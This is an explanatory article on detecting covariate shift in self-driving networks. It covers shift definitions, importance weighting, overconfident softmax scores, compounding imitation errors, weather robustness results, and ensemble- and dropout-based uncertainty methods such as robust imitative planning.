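# Detecting covariate shift in autonomous driving: when a neural network's predictions become unreliable

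## What covariate shift is and how it makes a driving network unreliable

A self-driving car relies on neural networks, programs trained by adjusting millions of internal numbers until their outputs match recorded examples. The recordings come from particular streets, seasons and times of day, but the car drives in others. Covariate shift is one form of this mismatch, in which the distribution of the network's inputs (which statisticians call covariates) differs from the one in training, while the correct output for any given input stays the same.

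Under such a shift, a network can lose much of its accuracy and still produce its usual kinds of output, such as a labelled box around a car, a planned path or a confidence of 0.9. Nothing in that output shows that it has become less accurate. This matters in practice, as the US road-safety regulator has been investigating Tesla since 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust involving its driver-assistance software. It is hard to say whether a car can detect the shift itself, partly because people use the same name for several different changes.

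### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output, such as the label "pedestrian". The training data follow a distribution p, made up of p(x), how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x), how probable each label is given the image. Let q be the distribution the car encounters on the road. Covariate shift occurs when q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y|x) equals p(y|x). A network trained mostly on daytime images and used mostly at night comes close to this, because the images are darker but the correct label for a cyclist is still "cyclist".

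Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues proposed this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012) after finding that the term was "not standardized enough". One definition they collected requires p(y|x) to change, whereas the usual definition requires it to stay the same.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change while each kind of object looks the same as before. For example, cyclists may be rare in the training city and common in another. The answers can also be measurements, such as the length of a car. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), a study of detectors that estimate the three-dimensional size of cars, used sales figures to calculate an average length of 4.40 metres in Germany and 5.15 metres in the United States. A detector that learned its box sizes on German roads is therefore biased towards lengths that are too short for cars in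 Miami.

Concept shift means that the correct answer for the same input changes. On an empty two-way street, for example, a car should keep right in Boston but left in Singapore. Semantic shift means that the input contains things for which the network has no label. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, a study from the car-parts supplier Continental, tested networks that could choose only among seven classes, such as car, pedestrian and traffic sign. They collected pictures of traffic cones, garbage cans, trains and animals, which belonged to none of those classes, so every answer the networks could give was wrong.

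Real weather rarely causes only one of these shifts. Rain changes the images and also empties the pavements, which changes the label frequencies. That changes p(y|x) for the ambiguous images, which matter most. For example, a grey smear at the roadside that was a pedestrian half the time in a busy city centre may be one only a tenth of the time on a wet motorway. *JAWS* (2022), which develops a way of auditing uncertainty under covariate shift, calls the constancy of p(y|x) "a strong but common assumption". Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems where the input causes the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. Object recognition would not qualify under their definition, because the pedestrian causes the pixels. They mention the case where p(x) and p(y|x) both change but set it aside as rare and too hard to solve, though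 it looks like the normal case on the road.

A change of city can combine several kinds of shift. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving policy on human driving in Boston and ran it in simulated Singapore traffic, where it reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. After it practised in a simulator built from Singapore's map, without any recordings of local drivers, the figure rose above 90%. The policy received the positions of lanes and nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so none of its failures came from the way Singapore looks. The road layout, the side of the road vehicles drive on and the way they interact had all changed.

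Driving papers are seldom strict about such distinctions. Diet and colleagues describe varying weather as "mainly covariate shift", and their definition of concept shift allows the inputs to change as well, unlike the 2012 definition. This loose usage matters little when the only question is whether the inputs have changed, but it causes problems when someone relies on a method whose proof requires p(y|x) to stay fixed.

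### The same network with more fog

A classifier might be right on 95% of images in clear air and 70% in fog. If 1% of its test images are foggy, its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 70 = 94.75%. On a coast where 40% of images are foggy, its accuracy falls to 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 70 = 85%. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of foggy images, since the network and its accuracy in each condition are unchanged. An engineer who saw only the 94.75% would have had little hint of trouble, because fog accounted for just 0.3 of the 5.25 percentage points of error.

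The same arithmetic gives the standard correction, importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Let loss(x) be the average penalty for the network's errors on input x. Under covariate shift it is the same in training and on the road, because p(y|x) is the same. The expected loss on the road is the sum of q(x) · loss(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) changes nothing:

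Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · loss(x), where w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each example counted w(x) times. An engineer who knows the weights can therefore estimate the error on the foggy coast without labelling any images from it. In the example, a foggy image has a weight of 0.40 / 0.01 = 40, and a clear one has a weight of 0.60 / 0.99, or about 0.606. Among 10,000 test images, 9,900 are clear, with 495 errors, and 100 are foggy, with 30 errors. The weighted count is 495 × 0.606 + 30 × 40 = 1,500 errors, or 15%, which is the correct error rate for the foggy coast.

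The estimate is also fragile, because four fifths of it rests on 30 foggy mistakes, each counted 40 times. Chance alone could easily have made that 21 or 39 mistakes, and the estimated error would then have been 11.4% or 18.6%. Real datasets can contain far less fog. The training set of Diet and colleagues held 36 foggy images out of about 25,000, so if 40% of the images from the road were foggy, each of those 36 would get a weight of about 280. One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 40 becomes 6.3, which makes the estimate less sensitive to chance but pulls it back towards the clear-air error. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best λ depends on things the engineer does not know, including how severe the shift is.

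If the training data contain no fog at all, flattening doesn't help either. Then p(x) is zero for foggy images, the ratio is undefined, and the average over the training data has no foggy examples to weight. With weights that sum to one, the estimated error would be 5%, the clear-air figure, when the true error is 15%. *Stratified Learning* (2021) formally requires that every input that can occur in deployment also be possible under the training distribution. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work goes further and assumes either that the ratio stays below some limit or that it is known exactly. Nobody knows the exact ratio for camera images with a million pixels. The training data also don't constrain what the network computes in regions where they contain no examples.

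### What the networks output, and why the score can stay high

A driving system typically uses neural networks for three jobs, although newer "end-to-end" designs train one model for all of them. A perception network takes in sensor data and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object. A trajectory-forecasting network takes the tracked objects and outputs several possible future paths for each, usually with a probability per path. A planning network outputs the car's own path or its next move. For example, Wang and colleagues' policy outputs a small change in position and heading ten times a second.

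Under shift, a perception network mislabels or misses things, while a planner's path deviates from what a human would have driven. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, trained only on Boston data. Its planned positions were off by 0.61 metres in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

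The formula for the class score does not measure distance from the training data, even though the score looks more like a built-in warning than any of the other outputs. The score comes from the softmax function, which turns raw class scores f into values that sum to one. The value for class k is exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f_r) over all classes r. These values depend only on the gaps between raw scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

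Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 as its input moves far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and inside each region every raw class score is a linear function of the input. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, an input multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting point, under a mild condition on the weights. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way of reducing overconfidence, does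 not prevent it, because the gaps still grow without limit.

Pixel values have a maximum, however, so no real image lies infinitely far out, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Some recent vision networks also use smoother units than ReLU, so the experiment by Hein and colleagues is better evidence than the theorem. They scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 99.9% confident, and then clipped the images to valid pixel values. The confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these noise images. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the same network's average confidence was 0.80, against 0.95 on ordinary test images, a much smaller drop than one would want.

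### A driver that makes its own shift

Besides outside causes such as weather or a new city, a network that learned to drive by imitation can also cause covariate shift through its own driving. Its training examples pair the situations an expert driver faced with what the expert did. Experts stay near the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. A small steering error therefore puts the network in a scene slightly outside the expert's distribution, where it is more likely to make another error, which can take it further outside. This case fits the strict definition of covariate shift better than fog does, because the right action in each situation is still whatever the expert would do, and only the frequency of the situations has changed.

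*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and the network errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, its first error takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it errs at every remaining step. A first error at step 1 then leads to T mistakes, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. Multiplying each count by ε and adding the results gives εT(T + 1)/2. The paper's general bound on the extra cost is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has an expected 0.1 mistakes if errors do not compound and about 5 if they do. For a twenty-second drive, the figures are 0.2 and about 20.

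Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do reach this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the network drive, has the expert label the situations it reaches with the correct action, and adds these examples to the training data. The total error then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Reweighting the original data would not have solved the problem, because it contains hardly any of these situations.

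Growth with the square of T is a worst case, and later papers have proved both slower and faster growth under different assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic and the network can represent it exactly, uses the same weights at every time step, and is trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are, even in systems that look harmless. It also finds that sufficiently varied expert data avoid the problem. It is unclear which result best describes a real car, since no one has checked these assumptions against one.

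Covariate shift occurs at least in simulated driving. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined SimLingo, a widely used camera-based model, and found that collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes. While driving, the model got into situations with much less time to spare before a collision than those in its training data. A low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of driving ability. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a popular simulator, calls low error necessary but not sufficient.

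### How far accuracy falls in real weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them without adaptation on real scenes from another dataset, ACDC. They scored each detector by mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Relative to clear weather, the score fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog, depending on the detector.

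The averages hide large differences between kinds of object. These are the losses for YOLO11m, the detector with the best score in clear weather:

| Object | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Person | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Bus | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Truck | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the environment alone, but their design cannot establish that. The clear images and the bad-weather images come from different datasets, so the cameras and streets change along with the weather, and they ran no clear-weather test on ACDC to separate these effects. YOLO11m even scored better on buses and trucks in fog than in clear weather, which is probably due more to the scenes than to the fog. Some of the samples are also very small, with only 22 trucks in the night images and 23 buses in the foggy ones.

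Two other studies tested networks without changing the dataset. Diet and colleagues added artificial rain and fog to their ordinary test images, and the accuracy of their most robust network fell from 94.8% to 83.0% in heavy fog and 72.9% in heavy rain, though simulated weather differs from real weather. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used only BDD100K. They set a detector's confidence threshold on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects, and at night it missed 28 to 36%. This loss is smaller than the 50% or more in the first study, but the measures differ. Taylor and colleagues add that a miss "leaves no trace at run time" because there is no box to which the car could attach an uncertainty estimate.

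### Two kinds of uncertainty, and how to score a warning

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a model's output. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. If fog hides the far side of a junction, more training will not reveal what is there. Fog can cause both kinds, because it hides things and because the training set may contain only 36 examples of it.

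Comparing predictions from several networks can help separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks trained on the same data each estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. If both output 0.5, their average is also 0.5, which has one bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin. Each prediction alone also has one bit, so the uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from the ambiguity of the image. If one network outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average still has one bit of entropy, but each prediction alone has only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from the difference between the predictions and count as epistemic. Deep ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, use this difference to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A single softmax score of 0.5 cannot distinguish the two cases, and *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Out-of-Distribution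 Detection* argues that the usual link between unfamiliar inputs and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for ordinary single networks.

Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches the fraction of its predictions that are correct. If a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and 90 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are correct in fog, it is overconfident by 0.2. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If 600 predictions at 0.9 are 90% correct and 400 at 0.8 are 70% correct, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

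A low expected calibration error (ECE) can be misleading in object detection. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, the ECE of YOLO11m improved from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night, while its mAP50 fell by more than half. The ECE calculation covers only the boxes the detector produced, so a missed truck does not raise it.

AUROC measures how well an alarm score ranks bad cases above good ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a shifted image, scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose four clear images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four foggy ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. Of the 16 possible pairs of a clear and a foggy image, the foggy one scores higher in 14, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

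AUROC summarizes a detector's whole ranking, while FPR95 describes its performance at one threshold. FPR95 is the percentage of shifted images that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images. If 30 of 100 shifted images pass, the FPR95 is 30%, and lower is better. These images are called false positives because the measure treats normal as the positive class. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept most shifted images. When Hein and colleagues used softmax confidence to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC was 0.85, but the FPR95 was 78%. Extra training on noise images, with a penalty for confident answers, raised the AUROC to 0.98 and cut the FPR95 to 12%. When the shifted images came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like the training ones, the extra training left both figures almost unchanged, at 0.85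 and 71%. Detecting fog is closer to the CIFAR-100 case, since a foggy street still looks much like a clear one.

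## The view that a network's own uncertainty reveals the shift

A softmax score is a poor warning of fog. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning, which applies probability theory to the weights of neural networks, think the same training data can yield a better one. They propose running several versions of the driving network and measuring how much their outputs differ. In 2017, Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and Rowan McAllister at Cambridge argued for using this approach in cars, and in 2020 Angelos Filos and others at Oxford built a driving planner based on it.

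### Why unfamiliar scenes produce disagreement

Many settings of a driving network's weights fit the recorded scenes about equally well. Suppose one network has learned to recognise cars mainly by the dark shadow underneath them, and another by the outline of the rear window. On sunny roads the two cues occur together, so both networks find the same cars. On an overcast evening the shadows vanish, and only the second network still finds the cars. The two networks' outputs differ, although no engineer collected overcast images or listed dusk as a hazard.

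Disagreement also depends on the task. If the sky turns an unusual colour and none of the networks uses the sky to find cars, their outputs still agree and the detector does not flag the shift.

The formal version treats the weights w as unknown. A prior p(w) gives the plausibility of each setting before training. Given the training data D, Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior p(w|D), which is proportional to p(D|w) · p(w). The prediction for a new input is an average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

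p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) · p(w|D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods replace it with an average over a few networks. How well these methods warn of a shift depends on how much those networks differ from one another.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) describes epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to earlier ones, and proposes that every component of a car pass its uncertainty on to the next. In the paper's example, an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across the car's path, and the perception network detects the vehicle but misses its flashing indicator. If the network passes on only its best guess, the rest of the software has no information that suggests a turn. If it also passes on a fair chance that the indicator is on, the planner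 can make the car wait.

Their real-world example was a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal (2017) suggest in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that a high uncertainty estimate might have prevented it. This is conjecture, since neither paper ran a Bayesian network on the scene.

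### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

Entropy separates disagreement from ambiguity exactly, for any number of networks. Let p₁ to p_M be the class probabilities from M networks and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) · Σ H(p_m) + I, where H(p) = −Σ p_k · ln p_k.

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, the mutual information I, is the epistemic part. It measures how much we would learn, on average, about which network to believe if we knew the correct answer.

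Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Suppose one network gives "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 nats of disagreement. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the total and the average entropy are both 0.693, so the disagreement is zero. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are closer together than those in the first example and give only 0.063 nats of disagreement.

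Kendall and Gal split the variance in the same way when the output is a measurement. Suppose three runs estimate the distance to the car ahead as 18, 20 and 22 metres, and each run also outputs a variance of 1 square metre for its estimate. The variance of the three estimates is 2.67 and the average predicted variance is 1, so the total is 3.67 square metres.

### Ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods

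A deep ensemble is the most direct way to get several networks. Engineers train M copies from different random starting weights, feed every camera frame to all of them and average the outputs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) presented this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and found that it gave higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution examples. The car must hold M networks in memory and do M times the computation for each frame.

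A chain of components has to combine their uncertainties, but McAllister and colleagues warned that uncertainties from ensembles "cannot necessarily be combined together in a meaningful way". Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) are more favorable to ensembles in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*. They treat the ensemble average as an approximation of the Bayesian integral, and report that ensembles tend to beat Monte Carlo dropout in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates. By then McAllister and Gal had helped develop a planner that relied on an ensemble.

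Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. If they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of predictions across runs serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that this approximates Bayesian inference. McAllister and colleagues concede that such approximations can underestimate the variance.

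Memory use stays low, but processing each frame can take too long. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image, and 50 dropout runs often slowed such a network 50-fold. At that rate, one image takes 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 104 metres. Graphics chips are much faster now, but the extra runs still multiply the computation. The added computation falls sharply if only the last few layers contain dropout, because the car can then compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

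Single-pass methods avoid repeated runs. In the simplest one, the network outputs an estimate f and a variance σ² together, and training minimises

(y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ · ln σ².

If the estimate is 2 metres off, the training loss is 2.0 for a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 for a variance of 4 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict large variances where its training errors were large. This adds negligible computation, but the variance reflects errors on the training data, and Kendall and Gal argue that it cannot identify unfamiliar scenes on its own.

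Some single-pass methods also try to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A mixture density network outputs several possible answers, each with a weight and a variance, and the spread among the answers serves as a proxy for disagreement. Arnez and colleagues rate it as needing little computation but poorly calibrated. Gal also co-developed a 2020 method that trains one network to group each class around a centre in its internal feature space and uses the distance to the nearest centre as the measure of uncertainty. This method requires a special training procedure.

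| Method | Work per frame | Networks in memory | Uncertainty it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M full runs | M | Both kinds |
| Monte Carlo dropout | T runs, or one run plus T runs of the last layers | 1 | Epistemic, and aleatoric with a variance output |
| Several output heads on shared layers | One run plus M short heads | Slightly more than 1 | Both kinds, with less variety |
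| Predicted variance | 1 run | 1 | Aleatoric |
| Mixture density network | 1 run | 1 | Both kinds in principle |

Kendall and Gal tested whether epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on 367 street images and ran it on photographs of indoor rooms. The average epistemic variance rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 on new street images to 0.0118 on the indoor photographs. The aleatoric entropy also rose, from 0.111 to 0.264, even though Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such inputs. The results from their depth-estimation network fit that statement better. Between outdoor scenes and rooms, its aleatoric variance changed little, from 0.485 to 0.461, while its epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

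The indoor scenes were an easy test, because a living room differs from an ordinary street far more than a foggy street does. A depth network trained on a quarter of the outdoor images had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on ordinary outdoor scenes, higher than the fully trained network had indoors. An alarm threshold tuned for one network can therefore be useless for another trained on less data.

### Robust imitative planning

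Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement among an ensemble of networks to choose the car's path as well as to raise an alarm. They called the method robust imitative planning. Each network learns from an expert's driving how likely the expert would be to follow a given path in a given scene. A path y is a series of positions, and the network assigns each position a normal distribution that depends on the sensor data x and the earlier positions. It multiplies the resulting densities to get the likelihood q(y|x).

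The signal for a shift is the variance of the log-likelihood across the K networks:

u(y) = Var over k of log q_k(y|x).

The value u is small when all the networks score a path as about equally expert-like, and large when one scores it as much more expert-like than another does. The planner then searches for the path with the best combined score, plus a term that rewards ending near the navigation goal. For the combined score, the worst-case planner uses the lowest log-likelihood any network assigns to the path, and the averaging planner uses the mean.

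Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts approaches one, and three networks assign these log-likelihoods to three invented plans:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive across the central island | −1 | −12 | −9 | −7.3 | −12 | 21.6 |
| B: enter fast and swing wide | −2 | −3 | −8 | −4.3 | −8 | 6.9 |
| C: slow down and follow the curve | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.3 | −6 | 0.2 |

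A car with only network 1 would choose A and hit the island. The worst-case planner chooses C, which only network 3 ranks first but to which no network assigns a very low likelihood. The averaging planner chooses B because it averages log-likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods directly would give 0.123 for A, 0.062 for B and 0.005 for C, so the planner would choose A, because the high likelihood from network 1 would outweigh the low ones from the other two networks.

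The method computes the alarm signal u only for the chosen plan, so whether the alarm goes off can depend on the planner. With a threshold of 5, the averaging planner would raise an alarm at this roundabout and the worst-case planner would not, though the scene and the networks are identical. Because u measures doubt about a particular path, it suits a driver who wants to know whether the next move is safe, but it is an unreliable measure of how unfamiliar the scene is.

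### The CARNOVEL tests

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, because the existing test was of little use for studying shift. Agents trained in one CARLA town could complete almost all of its routes in another. In CARNOVEL, agents learn from a rule-based autopilot in a single town and then face roundabouts, hills and turns that are not at right angles, none of which occur in that town. Another task has busier traffic. The benchmark runs each route ten times with randomised starting conditions, and a run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without an infraction.

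These are the success rates, in per cent, for four planners that use the same kind of network. The optimistic planner scores each path by the highest log-likelihood that any network in the ensemble assigns to it.

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 ± 11 | 47 ± 15 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 |
| Ensemble, optimistic | 69 ± 9 | 51 ± 21 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 |
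| Ensemble, averaging | 84 ± 14 | 65 ± 23 | 97.5 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87 ± 14 | 63 ± 5 | 87.5 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 |

The worst-case planner doubled the single network's success on roundabouts, and the averaging planner did best on hills. The optimistic planner also used an ensemble but did worse than a single network on roundabouts and abnormal turns, so the gain came from using the ensemble cautiously. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) found the same pattern with a simulated walking robot, where cautious ways of combining an ensemble's predictions substantially outperformed optimistic ones.

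The margins of error look wide, and on abnormal turns they overlap. Filos and colleagues label them standard errors, but the numbers match the standard deviation across the ten repeats. On hills, a 97.5% success rate over 40 runs means one failure, so nine repeats had a success rate of 100% and one had 75%. That gives a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points, the published figure. The standard error of the mean would be about a third of that, so random variation in the simulator's starting conditions is less of a concern than the table suggests.

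A bigger worry is the small number of routes, with only four on hills and five through roundabouts. By the same arithmetic, the worst-case planner completed two of the five roundabout routes in nine repeats and three in the tenth. Repeating a route ten times is weak evidence of how a planner would handle a different roundabout. In the busy town, an older agent with direct access to the simulator's internal state also matched the averaging planner at 65%, although Filos and colleagues write that their planners consistently outperform the alternatives.

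All these tasks change the road or the traffic. The planners used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The published results include no tests in fog, glare or darkness. On real recordings from Boston, the worst-case planner's predicted paths were off by 3.29 metres on average, compared with 3.64 metres for the single network. Filos and colleagues say they could not establish whether those recordings involved any shift.

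### Variance before a crash, and asking an expert

Filos and colleagues tested the alarm separately, because better driving does not prove that the variance detects anything. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval based on research into how long drivers need to react. They report that the ensemble's variance was a useful detector and that the single network's negative log-likelihood was not. They published the result as a plot, without an AUROC or a false alarm rate. The two sets of scenes also differ, because each method had its own crashes. The test supports the claim that disagreement among the ensemble's networks carries information a single network lacks, but it does not show how many alarms a driver would get on an ordinary trip.

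A variant called AdaRIP uses the alarm to decide when to get help from an expert. At every step, the planner chooses a path and computes its variance. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies a path, and the car drives it, stores the example and updates its networks. Filos and colleagues set the threshold on validation data to allow a chosen share of missed dangers. In DAgger, by contrast, the expert labels every situation the network reaches. The expert in the AdaRIP experiments was CARLA's autopilot, and success on the hardest tasks rose as the autopilot gave more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones.

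Speed is another obstacle. Filos and colleagues made planning 20 times faster by choosing among 64 stored paths instead of optimising a new one. This worked equally well in familiar scenes, but the stored paths were of no use in unfamiliar ones, so the car still has to optimise a new path there.

Later work has kept the expert and looked for triggers that need less computation or are better calibrated. *ELLIPSE* (2026) lists two such methods: EnsembleDAgger, which uses disagreement within an ensemble of networks, and ConformalDAgger, which keeps adjusting its prediction ranges while the system runs. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaces the separate networks with several output heads on one shared encoder, the part that turns sensor data into features. Each head predicts a distribution of future rewards,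 and the distance between these distributions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Another successor, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), uses disagreement during training to keep the car out of unfamiliar situations. It trains five networks on random resamples of an expert's steering and speed commands, then trains a separate driver that earns a reward of +1 where the five agree and −1 where they disagree. The cut-off is the 98th percentile of disagreement on the expert's data, so about 2% of familiar situations also count as disagreement.

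Its uncertainty measure is aᵀΣa, where a is an action and Σ is the covariance of the five networks' outputs. This counts only disagreement along the direction of the action, so it can miss other disagreement. If the driver keeps the steering at zero while the networks disagree about which way to swerve, that disagreement adds nothing to the measured uncertainty.

### Dropout for a perception network

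Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, applied the idea to segmentation. The three worked at ZF, a car-parts supplier, and wanted a monitor that engineers could wrap around an existing network without retraining it. They inserted dropout after every convolution layer of the finished network and ran each image through it five times. For every pixel, the monitor counts how often each class came first. If class i came first in v_i of n runs, the pixel's uncertainty is

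1 − exp(v_max / n) / Σ exp(v_i / n),

where the sum covers only classes that came first at least once. If all five runs label a pixel "road", the result is 0. If one run differs it is 0.354, and if two runs agree on another class it is 0.450. Vogt and colleagues wanted a formula that would damp small deviations, but this one jumps at the first dissenting run and then flattens. The uncertainty of the whole image is the average over its pixels, and a car could have several thresholds, for a notification, for slowing down and for a transition to a safe state.

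They trained one network on daytime street images and another on clear-weather images, then compared each network's uncertainty on each test image with its true error. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the images by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For the daytime network, the correlation was 0.68 by day, 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn. For the clear-weather network, it was 0.74 in clear conditions, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow.

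The uncertainty thus ranked images by error about as well under shift as without it, which is the most direct evidence from real bad weather for the school's view. Vogt and colleagues overstate this when they write that the method "guarantees expected model performance", because a rank correlation does not show how many bad images a given threshold would catch. They also compared the measure with ordinary confidence only on handwritten digits. When they rotated the digits by up to 90 degrees, accuracy fell by more than 90% and confidence by only 14%. Even so, confidence put the images in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation with error of about 0.84, against 0.93 for the dropout measure.

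To reduce computation, Vogt and colleagues spread the dropout runs over successive video frames, with one run per frame. Three frames then need three runs instead of nine. Dropout at a rate of up to 0.4 raised the segmentation error by less than one percentage point, so the same run could also supply the car's normal output. The method works only while neighbouring frames are nearly identical. When the window grew from three frames to nine, the measured uncertainty almost doubled, from 0.033 to 0.065, because the scene had changed. A lower frame rate had a similar effect. Driving fast could therefore also raise the uncertainty and trigger a false alarm.

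### Many paths from one network

Newer planners can generate many possible paths without an ensemble. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnDfuser, whose planner is a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible path remains. From 128 noise samples, it produces 128 paths for the next two seconds. It was only slightly slower than the planner it replaced, processing 29 frames per second instead of 33 on a high-end graphics card.

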